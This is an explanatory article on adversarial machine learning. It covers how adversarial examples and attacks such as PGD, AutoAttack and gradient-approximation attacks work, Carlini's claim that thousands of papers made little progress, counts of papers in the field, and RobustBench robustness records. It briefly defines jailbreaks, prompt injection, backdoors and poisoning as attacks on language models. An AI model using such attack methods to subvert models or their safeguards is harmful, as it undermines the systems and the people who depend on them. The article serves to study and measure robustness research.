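# Publication volume and problem-solving progress in adversarial machine learning

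## Adversarial examples and the claim that thousands of papers achieved little

Adversarial machine learning is the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a machine learning model fail, and of ways to defend models against them. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a leading image classifier mislabel it. Many thousands of papers have followed. Models' measured resistance to such attacks has grown much more slowly, and researchers disagree about how harshly to judge the field for this.

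Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* gives the usual illustration. It starts with a photograph of a cat that Inception v3, a classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, recognised correctly. Athalye arbitrarily chose "guacamole" as the wrong answer. A program then calculated how to change each pixel slightly to make the network more confident in "guacamole", applied those changes, and repeated the process a hundred times, keeping every pixel value within 2 steps of its original on a scale of 0 to 255. The finished picture looked identical to the original, but the network classified it as guacamole with high confidence.

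Random noise harms a classifier far less than deliberate alterations do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate alterations roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. For every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial version that was hard to tell from the original.

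### The defender's problem

A claim that a model is "robust" means little unless it specifies the attacks the model can withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask that every defense state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Without one, they argue, a defense is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker allowed to replace a photograph of a cat with one of guacamole would always succeed, but the attack would reveal nothing about the defense.

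The perturbation budget is the limit on changes to an input. For images, it most often caps how far any single pixel value may move, for example at 8/255 of the brightness range. Small differences in the stated limits matter a good deal. Athalye's first altered cat image stopped fooling the network when he rotated it by 22.5 degrees. With a budget of 8/255 instead of 2/255, he produced another that fooled the network at any rotation up to 45 degrees in either direction.

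Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls everything in between gray-box. Black-box attacks are more realistic, but researchers mostly test defenses under white-box conditions because these allow the strongest attacks and so give the most accurate picture of a defense. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the practical reason that full access is easy to get, because researchers publish the code of their defenses. Secrecy would be weak protection anyway, since Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for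 one network also fooled separately trained networks in 2% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defender's task into a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the population $\mathcal{D}$ that the classifier is meant to handle. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $S$ is the set of all changes within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change to each image that increases the loss the most. The defender solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that make the average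 of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Ordinary training solves the same problem without the inner maximization, which is why a model can perform very well on average and still fail under attack.

The formula also suggests a remedy called adversarial training, which involves attacking the model throughout its training and teaching it the right labels for the attacked images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already tried a quick version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger budgets, a network trained against a one-step attack could handle that attack but had no resistance to one that took several steps, so they trained against the multi-step attack instead.

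Researchers report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Measuring it exactly would require checking every permitted change to every image, which is usually infeasible, so testers run the best attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Because a better attack might succeed where these failed, the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. The figures that Mądry and colleagues gave for one network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, show how much this bound can change with the attack used. All of them use a budget of 8/255.

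| Attack on the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| White-box, 1 step | 56.1% |
| White-box, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Black-box, 7 steps, prepared on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Black-box, 7 steps, prepared on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

Someone who ran only the last test could have reported that the classifier was nearly invulnerable. Mądry and colleagues had some grounds for thinking that their strongest attack came close to the true worst case, because they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and the damage it did hardly varied. This did not prove it, and they acknowledged that rare, much worse changes to the images might exist.

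### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

On 21 July 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had written a series of papers breaking other people's defenses, spoke at the Vienna Alignment Workshop. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports 129 attendees. Many of his listeners worked on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and he presented his own field to them as a cautionary tale.

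His talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), began by comparing the two problems. A language model may refuse a plainly dangerous request but comply with a reworded version, called a jailbreak. Developers can easily make a model behave well on typical inputs, but they need it to behave well on the worst input. Researchers in adversarial machine learning had spent ten years on a much simpler problem of the same form. Carlini said they had written over nine thousand papers and made "very limited progress". Models under attack still could not reliably tell a cat from guacamole, which any five-year-old can do. As evidence, he cited a recently published defense that he could break by changing one character of code, and a chart on which the best robust accuracy had levelled off since 2020.

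Carlini therefore advised researchers to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial example problem. Suppose a research programme aims to build a model that never gives bomb-making instructions, whatever anyone types. The model would have to withstand every adversarial input, so the programme would need to solve the adversarial example problem, which is still unsolved, as well as new problems of its own. Carlini thought there were many ways to choose a goal that avoids this, but he did not describe them.

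The claim has become harsher as people have repeated it. Stephen Casper, another speaker on AI safety, quoted it in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* as nine thousand papers that "got nowhere". That version has some basis, since Carlini ended by warning his audience that they might have "nothing to show for it" in ten years. But his statement about his own field was that it had made limited progress on one small problem, and that is the version worth testing. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini wrote with three co-authors, takes a similar view. It describes progress on small changes to images as slow and the problem as largely unsolved, while the stronger claim in its title is about language models.

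### Why image robustness is a good place to look

Few research problems have such a clear test of success. The goal is exact because the right label is the one the image had before the attack. The attacks also run automatically, because the calculation used to train a network can be used to attack it, by changing the image instead of the parameters. Carlini contrasted this with ordinary software, where people have to search for bugs in a compiled program one at a time. He said he could tell within two days whether a new defense for an image classifier worked.

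For language models, there is no agreed mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model has given usable instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise. Text also comes in discrete pieces, so an attacker cannot adjust a word slightly in a promising direction, as they can with a pixel. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find better attacks than automated methods do. When asked in Vienna whether text might nonetheless be easier to defend, Carlini agreed that it might, since there are far fewer possible inputs to cover, but he worried that no one would be able to tell.

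An obvious weakness of the test is that hardly anyone wants to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. Carlini and colleagues conceded in 2019 that attackers limited to small pixel changes are a poor match for real ones. They defended the test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail more realistic tests, although a model that passes may fail them too. They also gave a reason to study the worst case even when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. But if a determined adversary cannot make the system fail, it is also unlikely to fail by chance.

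Carlini himself suggested that the standard problem, in which the attacker has complete access to the model and can alter every pixel, may have been too hard. This is a stronger objection to the critics' claim, because even excellent research can make slow progress on a very hard problem. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether that happened or the field wasted its time.

### What papers can be evidence of

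Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a field's inputs, outputs and outcomes. The inputs are people's working time, money and computing power. The outputs are mainly papers. The outcomes are changes in what the research is meant to improve, in this case how well classifiers hold up under attack. Carlini compared an output with an outcome when he complained that the field had made little progress for nine thousand papers. He said nothing about inputs, although a reader will probably assume that nine thousand papers took a great deal of labour.

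Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, said in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* that it was "great to see" the number of papers on adversarial examples rise exponentially, and credited the work with making the public more aware of the danger. An object from her own group's physical attacks is now in the permanent collection of the Science Museum in London. Her view conflicts less than it seems to with the claim that the papers achieved little, because public awareness is also an outcome, though a different one from robust accuracy.

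The number of papers can even rise while the best robustness anyone can honestly claim falls. This happens when a researcher publishes a paper showing that a celebrated defense does not work, which still adds to the field's knowledge.

Another reply to the charge of failure is that robustness started from nothing. Szegedy and colleagues could drive accuracy to 0% on every network they examined. In 2017, a network with ordinary training read 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a one-step attack. After adversarial training, the same design kept 89.3% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, their method reached the 45.8% in the table. They wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach", but called the CIFAR-10 figure "still far from satisfactory".

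The early papers also had aims other than raising a score. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what neural networks learn, and half of their paper has nothing to do with attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the weakness exists because networks behave too much like simple linear functions, and they used adversarial training to reduce errors on unaltered digits. Szegedy and colleagues had seen a similar benefit when they mixed adversarial examples into training, which brought a small network's error rate below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a comparable network trained with a standard technique alone. Carlini and colleagues likewise give several motives for studying defenses, including stopping real attackers and measuring how far machine perception still is from human perception, where a low score is itself a finding.

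This reply is convincing for papers that explain the weakness, demonstrate new attacks or use adversarial examples to study something else. It is much less convincing for a paper that proposes a defense and offers its robust accuracy as the reason to publish, because its authors made that score their goal. The strength of the complaint about nine thousand papers therefore depends on how many of them were trying to raise robust accuracy.

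## Counting the papers and the people

The figure of nine thousand papers in Carlini's complaint almost certainly came from a list he kept of arXiv papers on adversarial examples. arXiv is the public archive where most machine learning researchers post their papers before, or instead of, publishing them elsewhere. He included any paper that was mainly about adversarial examples or used them extensively, so an attack on a speech recogniser counted as much as a defense for an image classifier.

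Lorenz (2024) took the idea for a second list from Carlini. He uses nearly the same rule and warns that he may have missed some papers. Carlini gave a similar warning about his own list and said that some entries might not belong. In a reading list for newcomers, Carlini (2018) recommended a few dozen papers and called the full list "unfiltered".

A list confined to arXiv also leaves out work that never appears there. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of attacks that corrupt a model's training data, reports that a little over 65% of the papers it reviewed were on arXiv. If that share held for the whole field, the full literature would be about 1.5 times the size of the list.

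Duplicates are a smaller problem because arXiv keeps the same identifier for a paper through every revision. But people who combine several sources have to find duplicates themselves. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, lowercased every title, removed punctuation and extra spaces, and treated matching titles as one paper. This works unless the title changed between the preprint and the conference version.

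### How a program took over the list

Carlini stopped updating his list in September 2025. Waseda University's *New pages* announced a continuation, which a program updates from arXiv every week. The program chooses papers with a text classifier that the research group at Waseda trained on the 13,697 entries in Carlini's list. The classifier gives each word in a paper a weight, which is higher the more often the word occurs in that paper and the rarer it is elsewhere, and combines the weights into a score from 0% to 100%. The continuation shows every new paper that scores 40% or more.

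The group tested the classifier on papers not used in training and reports an AUC of 0.998, meaning that a randomly chosen paper that belonged on the list would score higher than one that did not 99.8% of the time. Even with that AUC, the list could include many unrelated papers, because papers on adversarial examples are rare. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years and used another simple text classifier to pick out those that might concern adversarial machine learning. It picked just over 10,000, or about one in sixty. In a collection of that size, a classifier that wrongly accepted only one in every 200 unrelated papers would add about 3,000 of them to the list.

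The total also depends on the 40% threshold. Waseda lists 226 papers for August 2026, but a 50% threshold would cut that to 171, and a 90% threshold would cut it to 40. No threshold would keep all the relevant papers and exclude all the others. Some of the low-scoring papers clearly do not belong, including one about Spectre, a security flaw in computer processors, and one about a mathematical game in which players divide their resources across a network. But a higher threshold would also remove papers on real attacks on language models, several of which scored between 40% and 45%.

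### Growth or a wider net

The published totals are from four dates. Carlini mentioned "1000+" papers in his reading list, last updated in November 2019. In his July 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he used both "over nine thousand" and "almost 10,000", so the table gives ranges.

| Date | Papers listed | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | over 1,000 | – |
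| July 2024 | 9,000 to 10,000 | about 140 to 160 |
| September 2025 | 13,697 | about 270 to 340 |
| 1 September 2026 | 2,806 more, chosen by the classifier | about 240 |

Rounding in the 2024 figure accounts for part of the apparent rough doubling of the field's pace after July 2024 and the apparent slowdown as soon as Waseda took over the count. If Carlini had counted almost 10,000 papers by July 2024, the pace over the next fourteen months was about 270 a month, not far above Waseda's 240. The average for the years before 2024 also hides any growth within them. Steady growth from 60 papers a month to 250 would produce the average of 155 shown in the table, without a sudden jump in 2024.

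Ordinary growth could therefore explain the rise to 13,697, but including a broader range of papers could also have contributed. Researchers were increasingly writing about jailbreaks in those years, and Carlini had to decide whether each of those papers was about adversarial examples. The choice of filter can also change the total by thousands. The search that found just over 10,000 papers appeared in March 2025, only six months before the list reached 13,697. At 270 papers a month, six months of new work would account for less than half of the difference. The search may have ended some months before publication, but some of the gap probably comes from the two counts' different selection methods.

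The counting rule changed in September 2025, when Waseda's classifier, a program with a fixed threshold, replaced Carlini's list. The combined total of 16,503 papers therefore mixes two ways of counting. Running the classifier on arXiv papers from earlier years would show whether its yearly totals match Carlini's. If they did, the combined series would be trustworthy.

The early figures are also rough. The "1000+" may already have been out of date in 2019, and people kept repeating it. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) still described Carlini's list as having "1000+ articles", though the list must have been several times longer by then.

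Reviews of smaller areas show yearly growth better, and they show that different areas grew at different times. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on the AI in self-driving cars, found 53 papers published within about five years, the first in 2017, and the yearly number rose exponentially. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers models that work on tables of data, such as records of network traffic, where publications rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off. A total for the whole field combines areas that are still expanding with others that have stopped growing.

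None of this shows whether adversarial machine learning has grown faster than machine learning as a whole. The figure of one paper in sixty is a single share for the whole ten years, so it cannot show a trend. That would require calculating the share for each year with the same filter. If the share were flat, the thousands of new papers would mainly reflect the growth of machine learning, not greater interest in adversarial examples among researchers as a group.

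### What the August 2026 papers are about

A sample of titles shows how much the subjects of the counted papers have changed. Waseda ranks each month's papers by score, and the sample is every fourth title of the 226 from August, or 56 in all. The table sorts them by title alone, using Zhang's definitions. An attack paper mainly offers a way to exploit a weakness, and a defense paper mainly offers a way to prevent, detect, reduce or rule out an attack. Zhang puts everything else under "other", which the table divides into evaluation (benchmarks, tests and surveys), theory, and applications with another purpose, such as protecting copyright. Titles can mislead, and another reader would classify several of these papers differently.

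| | Images or video | Language models and agents | Images and language together | Other or not stated | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Defense | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Theory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Application | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 10 | 18 | 5 | 23 | 56 |

Language models and the agents built on them are the subject of almost twice as many papers as images and video. Only two of the 19 defenses are clearly for images. One protects image compression, not classification, and the other makes traffic sign recognition more robust. Two more defenses may be for image classifiers, although this isn't stated in their titles. One adapts adversarial training to data in which some classes are much rarer than others, and the other protects models with several specialised parts.

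At most three of the 56 papers propose something that could raise robust accuracy on a standard image test. That is about 5%, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

The full list of 226 titles points the same way. In 58 of them, about a quarter, at least one of the following terms appears:

- **Backdoor** (19 titles): a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, usually during training, and uses later to control it.
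- **Poisoning** (13): corrupting the data a model learns from, or the documents it looks things up in.
- **Jailbreak** (12).
- **Prompt injection** (11): hiding instructions in a web page, file or other material that a language model will read.
- **Federated learning** (9): training one model across many devices without collecting their data in one place, which gives a dishonest participant a chance to sabotage it.

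These are real security problems, but solving any of them would not improve an image classifier's accuracy under small changes to the input pixels. The list had probably begun to cover them before Waseda took over. The classifier that scores papers for the list was trained on Carlini's own entries, and it gave one of the August backdoor papers 96%, so his list probably contained a good deal of similar work.

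It would therefore be unfair to judge the whole count by progress on image robustness. This objection is weaker for the years before 2020, when language models were a much smaller part of the subject, but we cannot use a sample from August 2026 to measure how much weaker.

### How many papers propose a defense

*AutoAdvExBench* offers a better estimate for the older literature, because Carlini and colleagues wanted to collect as many defenses as possible. They narrowed 612,495 papers to just over 10,000, then used GPT-4o, a language model, to pick out those that might propose a defense against adversarial examples. It selected 1,652, about one in six. The true number is probably lower, because they had set the model up to include doubtful cases so that it would miss few real defenses.

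On this estimate, perhaps 1,500 of Carlini's nine thousand papers were attempts to solve the problem he was complaining about. That is still a lot for the progress he described, but it makes his complaint roughly six times weaker.

A count of 1,652 papers would still overstate the number of separate ideas. Carlini and colleagues report dozens of versions of adversarial training that differ only in how the training is done, and they expected an attack on one to work on the others. They then chose 211 papers that were certainly defenses, came with public code and differed enough from one another to be worth testing separately. This figure undercounts the defenses because it leaves out every paper without public code, but it gives some idea of how much repetition there is.

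Other surveys find a much larger share of defenses, mainly because they cover different sets of papers. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) identified more than 400 papers published over three years at six leading venues. Defenses made up about 74% of those at machine learning venues but only 40% at computer vision venues. By contrast, in the review of self-driving cars, 48 of the 53 papers presented new attacks and only 8 presented effective new defenses, so at least three did both.

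Zhang tried to cover the wider field by collecting the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, he had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and journals and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. Zhang takes the overall imbalance as a sign that researchers have too little incentive to work on defenses.

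The ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. One review, on black-box attacks, cited 34 attack papers for every defense paper, while reviews of particular defensive methods cited more defense papers than attack papers. Since the ratio was only 1.24, a different set of 16 reviews could easily have reversed it. The gap between security venues and AI venues is harder to attribute to the choice of reviews, since both groups of papers came from the same ones.

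### Counting authors and money

Counting authors is one way to estimate how much work went into the papers. The 56 sampled papers list 294 names, or just over five each, which suggests about 1,200 names for all of August 2026. The number of people is smaller because some wrote more than one paper that month.

To find out how much smaller, we have to decide when two names belong to one person. Four of the August papers list a Yang Liu, each time with entirely different co-authors, so these could be anywhere from one to four people. Minghong Fang appears on two August papers with the same four co-authors, so this is almost certainly one person. The data also contains errors, such as an entry for June 2026 that splits the name Xiaoyong Yuan into two authors, "Xiaoyong" and "Yuan". A careful count would require comparing affiliations and co-authors as well as names, and some cases would still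 involve guesswork.

A count of people would also have to be converted into working time. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent, in which two people who each spend half their time on a problem count as one. Author lists do not show how much time each person spent. A doctoral student may have worked on a paper for most of a year, and a co-author for an afternoon.

At an average of 5.25 names per paper, the 2,806 papers in Waseda's continuation have about 14,700 names on them. They would represent about 1,200 years of full-time labour if each name stood for one month of work, and about 3,700 years if each stood for three. Both assumptions are plausible. Most of this labour went into subjects other than image robustness.

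Author lists also leave out people who do not publish. Zhang points out that companies have good reason to protect their models but little reason to explain how they do it. Academics usually write up the weaknesses they find, while an engineer who fixes one may never appear in the literature. A count of authors would therefore understate the effort spent on defense more than the effort spent on attacks.

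Funding is even harder to add up. Papers usually name their funders but not the sums. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation, the US Army, the Office of Naval Research and the German research ministry, among others. It gives grant numbers but no amounts. Looking up each grant would not produce a reliable total, because one grant often supports several projects, and adding up the full grants behind every paper would count the same money many times.

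The budget of a dedicated programme would avoid some of this double counting. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran one such programme, called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). But one agency's budget would leave out universities, companies and other governments, so it could only give a minimum for the field's total spending.

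## Measuring robustness on a fixed test over time

The effort put into adversarial machine learning is hard to measure, but results on its most popular test are easy to look up. The main table on the RobustBench leaderboard covers CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of 8/255. A copy from 2 April 2026 lists 98 defended models dated 2018 to 2024 and, for comparison, one ordinary model, which classifies 94.78% of unaltered photographs correctly and none under attack.

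### How a model gets its score

Researchers who want a place on the leaderboard must describe their defense in a public paper and share the trained model. The maintainers then run the test themselves, under white-box conditions, on the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

They use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, two of the leaderboard's founders, published in 2020. Most of it builds on the many-step method that Athalye used to turn his cat into guacamole. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, define one step as follows:

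$$\delta^{t} = \operatorname{proj}_{S}\!\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t-1},\, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\delta^{t}$ is the total change to the picture after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_{\delta} L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases the model's loss. The attack moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\alpha$ in its direction, and $\operatorname{proj}_{S}$ then pulls back any value that has moved outside the budget.

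AutoAttack's four attacks run in this order:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss** takes the steps described above, using the usual training loss, and adjusts the step size by itself.
2. **Auto-PGD with a margin loss** does the same but measures how far the right answer's score is ahead of its rivals. A model cannot weaken this attack just by multiplying all its scores by a large number.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, which counts if it fits within the budget.
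4. **Square Attack** is a black-box attack. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that bring the model closer to a mistake.

Each attack runs only on the photographs that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, so a photograph counts as robust only if the model gets it right under all four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to the variety of its attacks, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that an attack has run for long enough. Without fixed settings, researchers testing their own defense can overstate its robustness by choosing poor settings for the attack. AutoAttack was still the leaderboard's standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

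The maintainers also restrict which models may enter. A model's gradients must not generally be zero, because most of the attacks would then have no direction to follow. The model must always give the same answer to the same picture, and it must not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies one, since calculating gradients would then take a lot of computation. According to RobustBench's documentation, defenses that break these rules, other than those with provable guarantees, often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. The rules may exclude some good defenses, and *RobustBench* acknowledges that this could bias the leaderboard.

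Anyone may also submit the result of a stronger attack. If it gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the model's best known robust accuracy and ranks the model by it. AutoAttack issues a warning when Square Attack reduces accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the other attacks have finished. Square Attack does not use gradients, so its success where gradient-based attacks failed suggests that something has blocked the gradients. The maintainers added the warning after testing a defense with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

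### A top score that did not last

The model with the highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard, 75.28%, is not in first place. It comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which describes an addition to models that have already had adversarial training. A network calculates many intermediate quantities, called features, from each picture. MeanSparse replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself. The idea is that these small variations contribute little to ordinary accuracy but help attackers.

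This also removes information that an attacker needs. When a whole range of values produces the same result, a slight change within that range has no effect, so the gradient there is zero. The stronger test used backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the model unchanged but replaces the zero-gradient step with a smooth function when calculating gradients. With that adjustment, AutoAttack's first two attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 73.10%, lower than its accuracy without MeanSparse.

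The same thing happened to all three MeanSparse models in RobustBench's tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Model that MeanSparse modified | Robust accuracy before | After, under AutoAttack | After, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 record | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 record | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 record | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

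AutoAttack showed an improvement every time, but the stronger attack showed that the addition had made the model slightly worse. None of the three entries has a reliability warning. Bunzel (2026) still reports the uncorrected figure in *VanillaBench*, calling the first of these models the most robust on CIFAR-10 and giving its accuracy as 75.28%.

An earlier correction had a larger effect on the record. A defense from NeurIPS 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record until 2024. Testers then tried adversarial images generated against the model it was built from, and its accuracy fell to 64.20%. Without that correction, the leaderboard would show a large jump in 2021 and then almost no progress for nearly three years.

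Corrections this large are rare. The best known figure is lower than AutoAttack's for 16 of the 98 models, and the difference exceeds half a point for only four. This is somewhat reassuring about the rest of the leaderboard, but we do not know how many of the other 82 anyone has seriously tried to break with a specially designed attack.

### The record results

The table shows every result that set a record for best known robust accuracy, except one of 60.65% from the same month as the 65.87% result. Remaining error is the share of photographs the model gets wrong under attack. The last column restates robust accuracy on a scale explained below.

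| Source of the entry | Accuracy without attack | Best known robust accuracy | Gain in points | Remaining error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | – | 55.96% | −0.24 |
| ICML 2019 | 87.11% | 54.92% | 10.88 | 45.08% | 0.20 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 4.61 | 40.47% | 0.39 |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 88.25% | 60.04% | 0.51 | 39.96% | 0.41 |
| Preprint, October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 5.83 | 34.13% | 0.66 |
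| Preprint, March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 0.69 | 33.44% | 0.69 |
| ICML 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 4.13 | 29.31% | 0.88 |
| BMVC 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.38 | 28.93% | 0.90 |
| ICML 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2.64 | 26.29% | 1.03 |

The dates are approximate. The capitalized abbreviations are names of conferences, which usually take place months after a paper first appears online. For example, the NeurIPS 2020 paper was available well before October 2020, although the conference was in December.

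The first entry is the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. Starting there leaves out the initial rise from 0%. A robust accuracy of 0% is lower than that of a program that answers "cat" to every picture, which would score 10% because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

Almost all the progress came from five of the eight gains, and the other three are tiny. The BMVC 2023 result, for example, beat the previous record by 38 photographs out of 10,000, and a different set of test photographs could have reversed the order.

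As the record models became more robust, their accuracy without attack also rose, from 87% to nearly 94%. Bunzel reports that the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10, so the 2024 record model still makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs. Some of this gap in accuracy comes from differences in design. Over all 98 models, Bunzel found an average gap of 12.0 points from the best ordinary classifier, but only 7.6 points from ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

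### Whether the record has really stood since 2024

The April 2026 copy contains no models from 2025 or 2026, and there is little sign that any have been added since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' model as number one. Bunzel's July survey found the same total of 98 models, the latest from 2024.

Part of the reason may be that the maintainers have been less active. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the project's last code change as 31 March. A better model could therefore exist without appearing on the leaderboard.

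A defense that beats the leaderboard's 73.71% but isn't listed there is most likely to be a purification defense, which tries to clean a picture before classifying it. These defenses often use randomness or optimization, so the leaderboard's rules exclude many of them. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares several unlisted defenses, the best of which has 73.05% under AutoAttack at the standard budget. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 63.94% for the strongest version of its own method with a large network. Both figures are below 73.71%, and a stronger attack could lower them further.

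Self-reported results are also hard to compare with the leaderboard. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test photographs and left out one of the four attacks. It estimates that this made its scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, which is more than the margin of the BMVC 2023 record.

On this evidence, the record has probably stood for two years. That would not be unusual, because more than two years also passed without a new record between March 2021 and ICML 2023.

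### How much progress has slowed

Carlini said in a talk in Vienna that the best robust accuracy had levelled off since 2020. The records show a slowdown, but its size depends on the scale used to measure it.

Which rise was greater depends on whether we count the extra photographs that a model gets right or the proportion of failures that it no longer makes. The rise from 44.04% to 54.92% was 10.88 percentage points, and the later rise from 66.56% to 73.71% was 7.15. But the later rise eliminated 21% of the remaining errors, compared with 19% for the earlier one.

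Log-odds are a third option. The odds are the number of photographs the model gets right under attack for each one it gets wrong, which is 2.8 for the 2024 record model. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is robust accuracy as a fraction. Percentages have less and less room to rise as they approach 100%, and log-odds compensate for this. Going from 90% to 95% therefore counts for more than going from 50% to 55%.

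Measuring remaining error from 100% assumes that a perfect score is possible, which may be wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team and GPT-4 to classify the altered versions of the 2,629 test photographs that their record model got wrong under attack. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. Some showed nothing recognisable, and others looked so much like something else that most of the people made the same mistake as the model. If the three people had correctly classified every photograph that the model got right, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%.

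That study is small, and its ceiling may not apply to the whole series. Its altered pictures came from attacks on an unusually robust network, and earlier research had found that such pictures are more likely to fool people than those made by attacking ordinary networks. The ceiling for the 2018 model may therefore have been closer to 100%. The last row of the next table still uses 90.46% throughout.

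The table divides the series at October 2020, treating ICLR 2018 as May 2018 and ICML 2024 as July 2024.

| Scale | Yearly progress before October 2020 | Yearly progress afterwards | Early pace divided by later pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 9.0 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Log-odds gained | 0.37 | 0.10 | 3.7 |
| Share of remaining error eliminated | 18.5% | 6.7% | 2.8 |
| The same, measured from a ceiling of 90.46% | 23.1% | 9.7% | 2.4 |

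Progress slowed on every scale but did not level off. Between October 2020 and July 2024, the record models eliminated 23% of the remaining errors.

The choice of dividing date affects the comparison even more than the choice of scale. The table counts the October 2020 result, a jump of nearly six points, in the early period. Counting it in the later period makes the early pace only 1.8 times the later one in percentage points and 1.2 times in remaining error, which is hardly a slowdown. The starting date also matters. Counting from June 2017, when Mądry and colleagues first posted their paper, reduces the ratio in the first row from 4.3 to 3.1.

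There are only nine records, so a single result can determine whether the slowdown looks sharp or mild. The more recent records also used much larger networks and far more training data, so the scores alone do not show how much of the progress came from better methods.

### Other datasets, budgets and proofs

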